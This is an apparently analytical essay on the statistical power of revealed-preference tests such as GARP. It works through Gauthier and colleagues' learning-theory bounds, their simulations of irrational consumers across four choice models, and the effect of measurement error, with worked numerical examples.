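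In their setting, the analyst sees purchases at a fixed, infinite sequence of prices, and the bundles bought eventually come arbitrarily close to every bundle in some region. They prove that if the consumer strictly prefers x to y, both in that region, then finitely many purchases are enough to establish this through a chain of revealed preferences. They also prove that for any closed and bounded set of prices inside the relevant range, finitely many purchases are enough to predict demand to within ε. This second result holds at every price in the set, so it is stronger than a bound on the mean error.

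The proof of the first result is by contradiction. Suppose the consumer prefers x to y but the data never reveal it. One can then construct a different ranking that leads to the same choice at every price, as in Mas-Colell's example, but smoothness rules this out. The proof of the second result surrounds each wrong prediction with a neighbourhood of other wrong predictions that the same purchases rule out, and shows that finitely many neighbourhoods are enough.

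That last step shows that a finite number exists but gives no way to calculate it, because it depends on the consumer's unknown preferences. For any number of purchases fixed in advance, the data will leave some pairs of bundles unranked.

The analyst can calculate the precision reached so far. Suppose the consumer who bought (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) next faces prices (1, 1) with income 7. Both old bundles are affordable on this budget. If the consumer now bought more than 4 units of the first good, the new bundle would cost less at the first prices than the 10 spent there, and the new choice and the first would together violate GARP. By the same reasoning, the consumer can't buy fewer than 3. The two purchases therefore limit the third to between 3 and 4 units of the first good. At prices (1, 2) and income 11, however, they allow anything from 3 to 11 units.

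Kübler and colleagues obtain similar results when the analyst sees no individual purchases, only market prices and each person's endowment of goods. Varying one person's income while others' incomes stay the same shows how that person's purchases respond to income, which is sometimes enough to separate the individuals. Suppose, however, that two people have identical tastes and always spend extra income in the same proportions. Their tastes could be altered in opposite directions so that one buys slightly more of a good and the other slightly less, leaving total demand the same. An analyst who sees only a limited range of incomes can't detect this change from market data.

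Gauthier and colleagues cite the 2020 version as showing that one can relax the assumption of a known L when budgets are uniform. But all these results are for consumers who maximise a utility function. For them, revealed preference restricts purchases at budgets between the observed ones, as it did at prices (1, 1). An irrational consumer's purchases at those budgets needn't obey any such restriction, and without a known L we can infer nothing about them from the data.

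## From a learning bound to a guaranteed chance of rejection

Once the observed budgets are dense enough, any smooth choice function that fits the purchases lies close to the consumer's true one. So if a consumer's choices are far from every rational demand, eventually no smooth rational demand will fit them and the consumer will fail the test. Gauthier and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on power that holds for all such consumers at once.

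### The null, the alternative and the gap between them

Bronars's method keeps the budgets fixed and draws the consumer at random, so its power figure is an average over many imaginary consumers. Gauthier and colleagues instead fix one consumer, with choice function g, and draw the budgets at random, so their power figure applies only to that consumer.

The setup has three ingredients:

- The class 𝒢 contains every choice function with Lipschitz constant at most L, rational or not.
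- The null hypothesis ℱ contains the rational demands in 𝒢.
- The alternative contains every choice function in 𝒢 whose mean error under μ, measured against each member of ℱ, is more than ε.

Irrational consumers whose demand is within ε of a rational demand belong to neither group, so the theorems give no guarantee about them. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because departures from rational choice can be arbitrarily small, and a small enough departure will go undetected in any sample whose size we fix in advance.

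The gap can be large. Suppose an irrational shopper with smooth demand spends the share p₁²/(p₁² + p₂²) of income on the first good, and so buys the bundle on the budget line closest to the origin. Suppose also that income is 1 and both prices are uniform between 1 and 2. This shopper's choices differ by only 0.053 units on average from those of a rational consumer who always buys equal quantities of the two goods. With ε = 0.1, the shopper is therefore not in the alternative, even though the choices at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) violate GARP.

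We can also bound the distance to the nearest rational demand from below. We pair each budget with the one that has the two prices swapped. The two budget lines cross where the quantities are equal, and the shopper buys less than that quantity of the cheaper good both times. A rational consumer can't do this at both budgets, so at one of them a rational consumer is at least as far from the shopper as the equal-quantities consumer is. The distance is therefore at least half of 0.053, or about 0.027.

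### How many observations the class needs

Gauthier and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives a number of observations that is enough to learn a choice function in 𝒢. It combines Beigman and Vohra's learning theorem with a bound on the number of budgets in a bounded range that can be shattered at gap γ, which holds because such budgets must be at least 2γ/L apart.

The minimum distance exists only if there is a limit on how much choices respond to prices as well as to income. Gauthier and colleagues sometimes call the class "income-Lipschitz", but a limit on the response to income is not enough. The shopper who spends 80 percent on the more expensive good responds smoothly to income, but their choices jump when the prices cross. A consumer who tosses a coin at each price to decide whether to spend 20 or 80 percent on the first good also responds smoothly to income, and the class of all such consumers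 shatters any number of prices.

To see how few shattered budgets fit, suppose income is 1 and both prices lie between 1 and 2, so that a budget is a point in a square with sides of 1. With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, shattered budgets are at least 0.2 apart, so discs of radius 0.1 around them don't overlap. All the discs fit in a square with sides of 1.2. Each disc has an area of 0.0314 and that square has an area of 1.44, so there are at most 45 shattered budgets.

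For ℓ goods, with prices divided by income, Lemma 1 puts the sample complexity at no more than a constant times

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^ℓ + ln(1/δ)].

If we set L and the unstated constant to 1 and take ε = δ = 0.1 with two goods, the bracket is 5.3 × 100 + 2.3, or about 532, and the formula gives about 53,000 observations. For four goods it gives 5.3 million. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε, with δ still at 0.1.

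| Mean error ε | Two goods | Four goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,700 | 41,000 |
| 0.1 | 53,000 | 5.3 million |
| 0.05 | 1.4 million | 570 million |

Since the true constant may be well above or below 1, these figures indicate how the required sample grows, not how much data to collect. Halving ε multiplies the two-good sample by 27, while lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only about 460 observations to the 53,000.

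### The theorem

Let n(ε, δ) be a sample size at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in 𝒢 that fits the data has mean error below ε. Theorem 3.1 states that with at least n(ε, δ) observations, a revealed-preference test of ℱ rejects each consumer in the alternative with probability at least 1 − δ. The test's size is zero.

The proof is short.

1. Let g be a consumer in the alternative, so that every rational demand in ℱ is more than ε away from g.
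2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is a good one, in the sense that every function in 𝒢 that fits it is within ε of g.
3. Suppose that the sample is good and that some rational demand f in ℱ fits it. Since f also belongs to 𝒢, it must be within ε of g. That contradicts step 1.
4. So on a good sample no member of ℱ fits, and a test that rejects whenever no member of ℱ fits will reject.
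5. This test never rejects a consumer in ℱ, because the consumer's own demand always fits. Its size is therefore zero.

Gauthier and colleagues then define a revealed-preference characterisation of ℱ as a test with size zero that rejects whenever any other size-zero test would. Such a test rejects at least as often as the one in step 4, so the guarantee also applies to it.

The argument uses nothing particular to rational choice. The same five steps would work for any narrower theory in place of ℱ, such as rational consumers who spend a fixed share of income on each good. Narrowing ℱ enlarges the alternative, but n(ε, δ) stays the same because it depends on how rich the surrounding class 𝒢 is.

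### Solving for the other two quantities

The theorem gives a sample size for a chosen ε and δ. Analysts usually have the sample already, so Gauthier and colleagues also solve the relation for ε and for δ.

For fixed n and ε, let δ(ε, n) be the smallest δ for which n observations are enough under Theorem 3.2. The test then has power of at least 1 − δ(ε, n) against every consumer at least ε from rational demand.

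Theorem 3.3 fixes n and δ and solves for the distance. Let ε(n, δ) be the smallest ε for which n observations are enough. The test rejects, with probability at least 1 − δ, any consumer whose distance from rational demand exceeds ε(n, δ). Both theorems assume that n is large enough for such a δ or ε to exist.

I again set the constant in the two-good formula to 1. At 1,000 purchases and δ = 0.1, the guarantee in Theorem 3.3 then covers consumers more than 0.22 units from rational demand. At 50 purchases, the number in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, it covers only those more than about 0.4 units away. With income 1 and prices between 1 and 2, consumers typically buy about a third of a unit of each good, so a guarantee that starts at 0.4 is of little use.

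With this formula and ε = 0.1, Theorem 3.2 guarantees nothing at 53,000 observations, 90 percent power at 53,250 and more than 99.99 percent at 54,000. No real test's power rises that abruptly. The guarantee jumps because δ enters the formula only through a small added term, so nearly all of the required sample is needed to get any guarantee at all. The bound therefore doesn't show how power rises with n for a particular kind of consumer.

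The guarantee can be far from actual power, as the smooth shopper shows. To be sure the alternative includes this shopper, an analyst has to set ε at about 0.026. The covering argument, which has no unknown constants, then requires about 19 million purchases to guarantee 90 percent power. But the shopper's choices from two randomly drawn budgets violate GARP more than 5 percent of the time. If an analyst splits 120 purchases into 60 separate pairs, the chance that at least one pair violates GARP is above 95 percent.

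Two well-placed purchases are enough to reject rational choice for this shopper. The theorem requires far more because it needs enough data to learn the whole choice function at every budget that is likely to come up. Gauthier and colleagues describe their bounds as primarily existence results. The bounds establish that one finite sample size works for every smooth consumer far enough from rational demand and every sampling distribution. For sample sizes that an analyst might use, Gauthier and colleagues rely on simulations.

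### One good algorithm is not enough

Step 2 of the proof requires every function that fits the data to be close to the true one. But Gauthier and colleagues define n(ε, δ) through PAC learnability, as the smallest sample at which some algorithm does well, and a class can be PAC learnable without meeting the requirement in Step 2.

Suppose one consumer always spends half of income on each good, and each of many other consumers has its own finite list of budgets. At the budgets on its list, such a consumer also spends half on each good. At every other budget, it spends between 60 and 70 percent of income on the first good, and the digits of the exact percentage encode the whole list.

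An analyst can learn this class quickly by predicting an equal split until some purchase shows another percentage, then reading the consumer's list off that percentage's digits. If unlisted budgets come up at least a tenth of the time, 22 purchases have a more than 0.9 probability of including one, and the analyst then knows the consumer exactly. If they come up less often, predicting an equal split is rarely wrong. So 22 purchases are enough for a mean error below 0.1 in budget shares, whatever the distribution.

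Another analyst who sees the same equal splits could pick the odd consumer whose private list is exactly the observed budgets. This choice fits the data perfectly. But if the true consumer is the plain one and μ never draws the same budget twice, this choice is wrong by at least ten percentage points at practically every new budget, however many purchases the analyst has observed.

Suppose the null hypothesis consists of the odd consumers and the alternative is the plain consumer. The plain consumer is far from every odd consumer, and one algorithm learns the class from 22 purchases. But some odd consumer always fits the plain consumer's purchases, so the test never rejects. Theorem 3.1 would therefore fail here if n(ε, δ) meant the number of purchases the best algorithm needs.

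*Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) gives a more extreme case from learning theory. One algorithm learns a class of functions perfectly from a single observation, but an algorithm that can only obtain best-fitting functions from that class may fail to learn it.

Smooth choice functions don't have this problem. According to *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023), a finite fat-shattering dimension at every gap is equivalent to uniform convergence. Uniform convergence means that in a large sample, the average errors of all functions in the class are close to their true mean errors at once. A function that fits every purchase has no error on the sample, so its true error must be small too. According to *A Characterization of List Regression* (2024), if the dimension is finite, any best-fitting function also succeeds on data that need not come from the class.

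The covering argument guarantees a chance of rejection more directly, because its bound holds for every fitting function at once. Defining n(ε, δ) as the sample size at which every fitting function is near the truth, as in the theorem above, fixes the problem. About 338,000 observations are then enough in the two-good example.

The definition matters if someone later finds a way to learn demand from fewer purchases. A better algorithm improves predictions, but a badly chosen rational demand function can still fit the data. The power guarantee improves only if the new result applies to every function that fits.

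### GARP accepts more than the theorem's test

The test in the proof rejects when no rational demand with Lipschitz constant at most L fits the data, whereas GARP rejects only when no rational demand fits at all. If every rational demand that fits has a Lipschitz constant above L, the test in the proof rejects and GARP does not.

Two purchases are enough to show this. Suppose that at prices (1, 2), a consumer's spending on the first good rises linearly from 2 to 8 as income rises from 10 to 11. The consumer then buys (2, 4) at the lower income and (8, 1.5) at the higher one. For prices close to (1, 2), this choice function has a Lipschitz constant of about 10, so an analyst who assumes L = 15 counts it as smooth. The two budgets are nested, so the purchases satisfy GARP.

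Suppose a rational demand fits both, so its purchases of the first good must rise from 2 to 8 as income rises from 10 to 11. Consider a small step along the way, where demand is x units and raising income by h adds Δ units. If the price of the first good also rises by h/x, the old bundle costs exactly the new income, so the consumer can still afford it. A rational consumer will buy no more than x units of the first good, because a bundle with more of it would have been cheaper than the old one at the old prices, and the two choices would violate GARP.

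So the price rise of h/x on its own lowers demand by at least Δ units. Demand therefore changes by at least xΔ/h per unit of price. This rate can't exceed the demand's Lipschitz constant, so xΔ is at most that constant times h. Summing these inequalities over the small steps from income 10 to income 11 gives (8² − 2²)/2 = 30 on the left and the Lipschitz constant on the right, so any rational demand that fits these two purchases has a constant of at least 30.

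The test with L = 15 rejects these purchases, but GARP does not. Suppose μ draws only these two budgets, each half the time. A rational demand with a constant of 15 that buys 2 units at the lower income can buy at most 5.8 at the higher one. On average, every such demand is more than one unit away from this consumer. The consumer is therefore well inside the alternative, yet GARP has no power for any n, so Theorem 3.1 does not apply to GARP.

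Gauthier and colleagues' definition of a characterisation is consistent with this. GARP characterises rational demand with no limit on L. Characterising rational demand with a given limit would require a different set of conditions on the data, and Kübler and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had found one. Smoothness with no limit on how fast demand changes is much easier to characterise. Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that smooth preferences can explain a list of purchases exactly when the data satisfy the strong axiom and the consumer never buys the same bundle at two different budgets.

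A rational consumer can also fail the theorem's test. The purchases (2, 4) and (8, 1.5) could come from a utility maximiser whose demand has a constant of 30 or more. The test has size zero only among rational consumers whose constant is within the assumed limit L, so a rejection may mean that the consumer is irrational or merely that L was too low. GARP doesn't depend on L, which is a good reason to prefer it even where its power is lower.

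A guarantee for GARP itself needs a further argument. Such an argument exists if μ gives positive probability to every region of the budget range, a condition that rules out the two-budget distribution above.

1. A consumer in the alternative must violate GARP at some list of budgets in the range. Otherwise the consumer's choice function would maximise some ranking at every budget, and so would itself be a rational demand in the class.
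2. Some of the revealed preferences in the violating cycle may be exact ties. Raising the incomes slightly, by a suitable amount at each budget, makes them all strict (provided that the incomes are not already at the top of the range). The limit on how fast choices change keeps the other links intact.
3. When every link is strict, small changes don't break the cycle. Each budget in it therefore has a small region around it such that purchases from all of these regions together violate GARP. If the regions have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that n draws miss at least one is at most (1 − q₁)ⁿ + (1 − q₂)ⁿ + …, which goes to zero.
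4. The same regions also expose every consumer whose choices are close enough to this one's. The choice functions in 𝒢 form a compact set, as do those in 𝒢 at distance ε or more from ℱ, so finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the whole alternative. The largest of their sample sizes works for everyone.

Kübler and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning for rational consumers, and it has the same weakness here. It shows that for a given μ, some sample size gives GARP a power of at least 1 − δ against the whole alternative, but it doesn't give that size. Finding it would require a lower bound on how likely the violating regions are, given ε, L and μ. GARP probably rejects rationality for the smooth shopper within 120 purchases, which suggests that the required size is often small. Unlike n(ε, δ), it also depends on μ. This is unavoidable because GARP has almost no chance of rejecting when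 μ is close to the two-budget distribution.

### Departures at rare budgets hardly count

The distance between a consumer and rational demand is a mean over budgets drawn from μ, so rare budgets contribute very little to it. When income is 1 and prices are between 1 and 2, no two choices are more than 1.41 units apart. Suppose a shopper follows a smooth rational demand except during sales, which account for one draw in a hundred. Whatever the shopper buys during sales, the distance is at most 0.014. With ε = 0.1, such a shopper would have to depart from that demand on at least 7 percent of draws to belong to the alternative.

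This standard suits an analyst who wants to predict purchases at the prices the shopper usually faces, because mistakes at rare prices matter little. It is the wrong standard for predicting the effect of a new tax, which may create budgets that μ hardly ever produces. A consumer who is close to rational under μ may be far from rational under the distribution that applies after the tax.

Changing only μ can also move the same consumer in or out of the alternative. The smooth shopper is between 0.027 and 0.053 from rational demand if prices are uniform, but at least 0.074 away if μ draws only the prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), each half the time. In the second case, five purchases include both budgets, and so violate GARP, with probability 94 percent.

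If μ instead draws only budgets with the same prices, the alternative shrinks a great deal. Any spending pattern at fixed prices satisfies GARP, and if the pattern changes slowly enough with income, a rational demand within the limit L may reproduce it exactly. The consumer's distance from rational demand is then zero, whatever the consumer would do at other prices, so the theorem still holds but doesn't apply to that consumer.

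The theorem also assumes that the n budgets are independent draws from a single distribution. A laboratory computer can generate budgets this way, but in shops this week's prices are usually close to last week's, and over many years both prices and incomes drift upwards. A household panel with 500 weekly purchases may then contain far fewer than 500 independent budgets, and the formulas can't be used to work out how many.

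## Sample sizes found in simulations

For four goods, the learning bound requires millions of purchases. To study samples of a realistic size, Gauthier and colleagues simulated consumers who are not rational and counted how many purchases a test needs to detect them.

Gauthier and colleagues start with rational consumers who have Cobb–Douglas demand for four goods. Each consumer's budget shares are four random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to add up to 1. The researchers then distort the demand by an amount ε, which runs from 0.02 to 0.25 in steps of 0.01. Prices are uniform between 0.01 and 10, and incomes between 1 and 6. With 500 such consumers, the researchers look for the smallest number of purchases at which a test rejects rationality for at least 90 percent of them. Prices vary more than in most real data, and Gauthier and colleagues expect this to help the tests.

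### The four models

The simulations compare tests of four models. The broadest is utility maximisation, which GARP tests. The other three add assumptions about the consumer's tastes.

Tastes are homothetic if scaling two bundles up or down together never changes which one the consumer prefers. At fixed prices, a homothetic consumer buys goods in the same proportions at every income. Varian (1983), in *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, showed how to test for this. Because the proportions never change, an analyst can rescale any purchase to any income, so the test can find violations even when one budget contains the other. The shopper who spends 80 percent on the more expensive good passed GARP when buying (2, 4) with an income of 10 and (8, 4) with an income of 20. A homothetic consumer who buys (8, 4) with 20 would buy (4, 2) with 10, which conflicts with choosing (2, 4). The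 homotheticity test therefore rejects this shopper after the same two purchases.

Tastes are weakly separable if the goods fall into groups and the consumer's ranking of bundles within one group doesn't depend on what is in the others. With two groups, utility has the form w(v₁, v₂), where v₁ depends only on the first group and v₂ only on the second. The exact test is computationally hard, so Gauthier and colleagues check only conditions that all weakly separable tastes must satisfy. Some tastes that aren't weakly separable also satisfy these conditions, so the exact test might need fewer purchases to reject weak separability than the simulations suggest.

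The fourth model, expected utility, describes choice under risk. The simulation has two equally likely states, and an expected-utility maximiser values a plan at the average of u(bundle in the first state) and u(bundle in the second), with the same function u in both. The test comes from *Expected utility maximization and demand behavior* (1986), by Richard Green and Sanjay Srivastava. It resembles the Afriat inequalities, except that each state's bundle gets its own utility number and the analyst divides prices by probabilities.

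Unlike GARP, a test of expected utility maximization can reject after one purchase. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, work out the case with one good per state. The model requires the consumer to buy less of the good in whichever state has the higher price relative to its probability, so a single purchase that does the opposite refutes expected utility maximization.

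Purchases that violate GARP refute all three narrower models, since each is a kind of utility maximisation. Exact tests of these models therefore never need more purchases than a GARP test does. The simulations can show how many fewer they need.

### How the simulated consumers depart from rationality

Suppose the price of good 2 rises and the consumer gets just enough extra income to afford the old bundle. The resulting change in purchases of good 1, per unit of price, is an entry of the Slutsky matrix. In general, the entry for goods i and j is

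Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂I.

For smooth rational demand this matrix is symmetric, so the effect of price 2 on good 1 equals the effect of price 1 on good 2. For a Cobb–Douglas consumer with shares α₁ and α₂, both effects equal α₁α₂I/(p₁p₂).

The distortion breaks this symmetry by shifting spending from good 2 to good 1, and from good 4 to good 3. Before scaling, the consumer buys an extra

(I/p₁)² × p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

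units of good 1 and cuts spending on good 2 by the same amount of money. Goods 3 and 4 follow the same formula with their own prices. The consumer still spends exactly the available income, and would still buy the same bundle if all prices and income doubled.

To make ε comparable across consumers, Gauthier and colleagues divide the distortion by a measure of the asymmetry it causes. The measure is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of half the difference between the Slutsky matrix and its transpose. After scaling, this norm should equal 1, so multiplying the distortion by ε should give an asymmetry of size ε.

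An ε of 0.02 can be large relative to the Slutsky matrix. Take a consumer with equal shares, an income of 3.5 and all prices at 5, which are ordinary values in this simulation. Without distortion, this consumer buys 0.175 units of each good, and all the cross-price entries are 0.00875. If the scaling makes the norm 1 at this budget, then at ε = 0.02 the consumer buys 0.316 units of goods 1 and 3 and 0.034 units of goods 2 and 4, so even the smallest deviation in the simulation shifts 40 percent of the consumer's income between goods. From ε = 0.03 upwards, the consumer buys negative amounts of goods 2 and 4.

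Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that quantities can be negative and consider this harmless because revealed-preference theory still applies. However, their theorems assume that quantities are never negative, so they don't cover consumers with negative quantities.

The paper doesn't specify whether the scaling happens separately at each budget or once for each consumer, and both options cause problems. A single factor for each consumer can't make the norm 1 at every budget. If the first price in the example falls from 5 to 0.5, the difference between S₁₂ and S₂₁ before scaling becomes about 180 times larger, so a single factor would produce very different distortions at low and ordinary prices. If the scaling happens at each budget, doubling all prices and income leaves the affordable bundles unchanged but halves the norm, so the scaled distortion doubles. The consumer would then buy different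 bundles from the same budget, which is a second kind of irrationality that ε isn't meant to measure.

The appendix also wrongly states that only the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) become asymmetric. At the example budget, the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) are just as asymmetric, because the distortion also changes how the consumer spends extra income. If the code leaves these pairs out, an ε given as 0.02 at that budget is really 0.028. This error would change the scale of ε but not the order of the models by much.

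The power curves looked similar when Gauthier and colleagues gave the first pair of goods a weight of 10 percent and the second pair 90 percent, rather than splitting the distortion evenly.

### How many purchases each test needed

Gauthier and colleagues summarise each power curve with a fitted line, log n = β₀ + β₁ log ε, where log is the natural logarithm and n is the smallest sample that gives 90 percent power. For utility maximisation, β₀ is 2.6448 and β₁ is −0.4573. At ε = 0.02, this gives log n = 4.434, or about 84 purchases.

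The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but two other curves in the appendix, which relate log n to ε and to 1/ε, show that the logarithms are natural. With natural logarithms, all three fits imply that the sample for utility maximisation shrinks by a factor of between 2.6 and 3.6 over the simulated range. With base 10, the factors would be 3.2, 9 and 19, which can't all describe the same data.

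The table gives the sample sizes from the main fit, with the range across all three fits in brackets.

| Model | Purchases needed at ε = 0.02 | Purchases needed at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation (GARP) | 84 (62–111) | 27 (24–31) |
| Weak separability | 30 (24–38) | 13 (12–14) |
| Expected utility | 19 (13–29) | 5 (4–6) |
| Homotheticity | 11 (11–12) | 11 (11) |

The fits nearly agree at large deviations but not at small ones, where the choice of curve almost doubles the required sample size for GARP. They match the paper's description of its power curves, in which utility maximisation and weak separability need large samples at small deviations and the other two models need modest ones. The simulation also adds a little noise, since a rejection rate near 90 percent among 500 consumers has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

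Gauthier and colleagues rank the models by β₀ and conclude that utility maximisation requires the largest sample, followed by homotheticity, weak separability and expected utility. But β₀ is the logarithm of the sample at ε = 1, which is four times the largest deviation they simulated. Within the simulated range, weak separability always requires more purchases than homotheticity. Expected utility requires more than homotheticity when ε is below about 0.05, and fewer above that. In the appendix, they rank the models by the intercept of another fit, which corresponds to ε = 0, and get a different order, with homotheticity last.

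The flat line for homotheticity is odd, because the undistorted consumers are homothetic and the required sample must therefore grow without limit as ε shrinks to zero. Yet the test needs 11 purchases both at ε = 0.25 and at a twelfth of that value. Even the smallest simulated deviation is probably a large departure from homotheticity, as the 40 percent shift in spending suggests. If so, the simulations don't show how any of the tests perform on deviations that an economist would call small.

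### Why the sample grows so slowly

By the fitted line, halving the deviation raises the sample that GARP needs by 37 percent. In the learning bound for four goods, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the sample by more than a hundred. Gauthier and colleagues note that the fitted exponent, −0.46, is within the limit set by their bound, a power of 6 in 1/ε. That check is very easy to pass, because the bound has to cover every smooth consumer and every sampling distribution, while the simulation uses one family of consumers and one distribution.

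Each purchase also contributes more to a GARP test than the bound accounts for, because it can conflict with every earlier purchase. The number of possible conflicts therefore grows much faster than the number of purchases. With 27 purchases there are 351 pairs to compare, and with 84 there are 3,486, in addition to longer cycles.

The theorems and the simulations measure ε in different units. In the theorems, ε is the average distance in quantities between the consumer's choices and the nearest rational demand. In the simulations, it is the size of an asymmetry in a matrix of price effects. At the example budget, a simulated ε of 0.02 moves the bundle by 0.28 units, 14 times the value of ε. A simulated ε therefore can't be used in the theorem's formula, and it doesn't follow that 84 purchases are enough for every consumer who is 0.02 units from rational demand. The exponents are easier to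 compare than the levels, because a change of units doesn't affect an exponent as long as the distance from rational demand grows in proportion to the asymmetry.

The sample sizes would be more useful if the deviations were expressed as a share of income moved, like the randomised share of spending that Hjertstrand uses.

### Expected utility fails before any distortion

Expected utility seems to be the easiest model to reject at large deviations, and rejecting it takes at most 19 purchases in the main fit. This is probably partly because most of the simulated consumers violate it even without the distortion.

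The paper doesn't specify how the four goods are divided between the two states, but the natural reading is two goods in each. On that reading, a Cobb–Douglas consumer maximises expected utility only if the shares are the same in both states, since the states are equally likely and u is the same in each. Randomly drawn shares practically never meet this condition.

Suppose a consumer spends 40 and 30 percent of income on the two goods in the first state, and 20 and 10 percent on the same goods in the second. With an income of 5, and both goods priced at 5 in the first state and 4 in the second, this consumer buys (0.4, 0.3) for the first state and (0.25, 0.125) for the second. Swapping the two bundles would cost 4.675, leaving 0.325 of income unspent. Since the states are equally likely, the swap would not change expected utility, so no expected-utility maximiser who likes having more would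 make the original purchase. The consumer is still rational in the ordinary sense, and GARP would never reject them.

With prices drawn as in the simulation, about 13 percent of this consumer's purchases could be made cheaper by swapping the bundles. The chance that this is true of at least one of 17 purchases is above 90 percent. The main fit gives a required sample of 19 purchases for expected utility at the smallest deviation, so the unequal shares alone could account for roughly all of that result. They can't fully explain the results at larger deviations, where the required sample drops to 5.

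Gauthier and colleagues could check this by running the simulation with ε = 0. The tests of utility maximisation, homotheticity and weak separability would then reject no one, because Cobb–Douglas consumers satisfy all three models. If the expected-utility test still rejected most consumers, its apparent sensitivity would come from the consumers' starting shares. The researchers could also give each simulated consumer the same shares in both states before adding the distortion.

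### What the simulations imply about GARP's record

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that GARP may succeed empirically partly because its test has limited power to detect small deviations, while expected utility may fail so often in experiments because its test detects even negligible ones.

The suggestion about GARP is plausible. The experiment by Choi and colleagues had 50 purchases, which by the fitted line give 90 percent power only when ε is above about 0.06. The hospital patients whose token purchases Varian analysed faced seven budgets each, too few for GARP to reach 90 percent power at any deviation in the simulation. These comparisons are rough, because the real studies had different numbers of goods and different prices. But if the smallest simulated deviations move a large part of income, GARP's weakness is more serious than the paper claims, since the test would be missing big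 mistakes as well as small ones.

Low power can't explain every case in which consumers appear rational, though. Most of the American households that Cherchye and colleagues studied violated GARP, even though each had only 26 periods of data, about one fewer than a GARP test needs at the largest simulated deviation. Those households count as nearly rational only because their efficiency indices are high.

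The claim about expected utility has much weaker support. A narrower theory is always at least as easy to reject, so some of the difference in rejection rates must come from the theories themselves. But the simulations don't show that the expected-utility test reacts to negligible departures, because the smallest simulated departures may not be negligible and consumers with unequal shares in the two states don't maximise expected utility to begin with.

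## Measurement error and small violations

Suppose a rational consumer always buys equal quantities of two goods. At both budgets in the two-budget example, this consumer buys (10/3, 10/3), the bundle where the budget lines cross. If the records are exact, the GARP test never rejects. Now suppose each record lands slightly to one side of the true bundle along the budget line, with both sides equally likely. In half the records at each budget, the consumer then appears to buy too little of the cheaper good. One such record at each budget is enough to violate GARP.

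With one purchase at each budget, the errors produce a GARP violation a quarter of the time. With ten purchases, each equally likely to come from either budget, they do so about 89 percent of the time, and the rate approaches 100 percent as the number of purchases grows. Errors of a thousandth of a unit produce violations as often as errors of half a unit. With ten purchases, even tiny errors therefore raise the test's size from zero to at least 89 percent.

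Other rational consumers are much less likely to fail the test because of measurement error. The one who buys (4, 3) and (3, 4) fails only if the records understate the cheaper good by more than 2/3 of a unit at both budgets. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.25 units, the chance of this for a pair of purchases is about 1 in 70,000. But the risk grows as an analyst adds budgets, because more of the budget lines cross near any given consumer's choices.

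Errors are common in the data economists use. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, mention survey respondents who misremember their spending, laboratory subjects whose hands slip, and household scanner data that miss discounts. They cite a comparison of one scanner panel with a retailer's records, in which about 90 percent of the quantities but only half of the prices matched exactly.

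### Whether the power guarantees survive noise

Gauthier and colleagues remark that smooth choice functions remain learnable when the recorded purchases contain additive errors with mean zero and finite variance, and conclude from this that their results remain valid. Learnability under such errors is a known result in learning theory, but it doesn't imply their conclusion.

Noisy purchases can fail GARP even when some method can learn the choice function from them. The consumer who buys equal quantities, for example, has a perfectly learnable choice function and still fails the test nearly every time.

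The proof of the power guarantee also fails, because it relies on choice functions that fit every purchase exactly. Suppose there are two goods, an income of 1, prices between 1 and 2, and L = 1. Among 100 budgets drawn uniformly, the closest two are on average about 0.007 apart, so a function in the class can differ by only about 0.007 units between them. If the recording errors are a few hundredths of a unit, the two recorded bundles will usually differ by more than that. No function in the class then fits, and the test in the proof rejects the consumer, rational or not.

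Learnability supports a different test. Suppose an analyst can estimate the choice function to within ε/2 with probability 1 − δ, despite the noise, and rejects only if the estimate is more than ε/2 from every rational demand. A rational consumer then fails with probability at most δ, and a consumer more than ε from rational demand fails with probability at least 1 − δ. This test has a known size, but unlike a GARP test, it needs an estimate of the whole choice function.

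Gauthier and colleagues also repeated their simulations with a normal error added to each quantity. They gave the error a standard deviation of 0.25, truncated the error at 50 percent of the true quantity, and rescaled each bundle to cost the consumer's whole income. The power curves looked much like the earlier ones, and the paper concludes that the noise is inconsequential. But every consumer in these simulations is irrational, and even a test that rejected everybody would have excellent power curves. Measuring how often the test rejects by mistake requires simulating rational consumers.

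The noise can also be large relative to the purchases. At an income of 3.5 and prices of 5, a consumer with equal shares buys 0.175 units of each good, which is less than the standard deviation of the error, so the recorded quantity is almost equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times the true one. A rough calculation for such a consumer, with prices and incomes drawn as in the simulation, suggests that noise alone makes one or two pairs of purchases in 10,000 violate GARP. With 27 purchases, a few percent of rational consumers would fail the test. With 84, the sample GARP needed at the smallest deviation, perhaps a third would fail. A simulation with ε = 0 would give more precise figures.

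### The smallest error that restores consistency

In 1985 Varian proposed asking how large the recording errors would have to be for the true purchases to satisfy GARP. The analyst looks for the corrected bundles that satisfy GARP with the smallest sum of squared changes from the recorded ones.

The smallest correction to the violating pair (2, 4) and (4, 2) moves the bundles just past (1.8, 3.6) and (4.2, 2.4), which both cost 9 at the first prices. Past those points, the second bundle costs more than the first, so the consumer could not have afforded it when buying the first. The sum of squared changes is 0.4.

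To turn this into a statistical test, suppose that the errors in the four recorded quantities are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Their sum of squares then exceeds 9.49σ² only 5 percent of the time. If the consumer is rational, undoing these errors restores consistency, so the smallest correction that does so has a sum of squares no larger than that of the errors. A test that rejects rationality when the smallest sum of squares exceeds 9.49σ² therefore wrongly rejects a rational consumer at most 5 percent of the time. In the example, the test rejects rationality if σ is below about 0.21 units.

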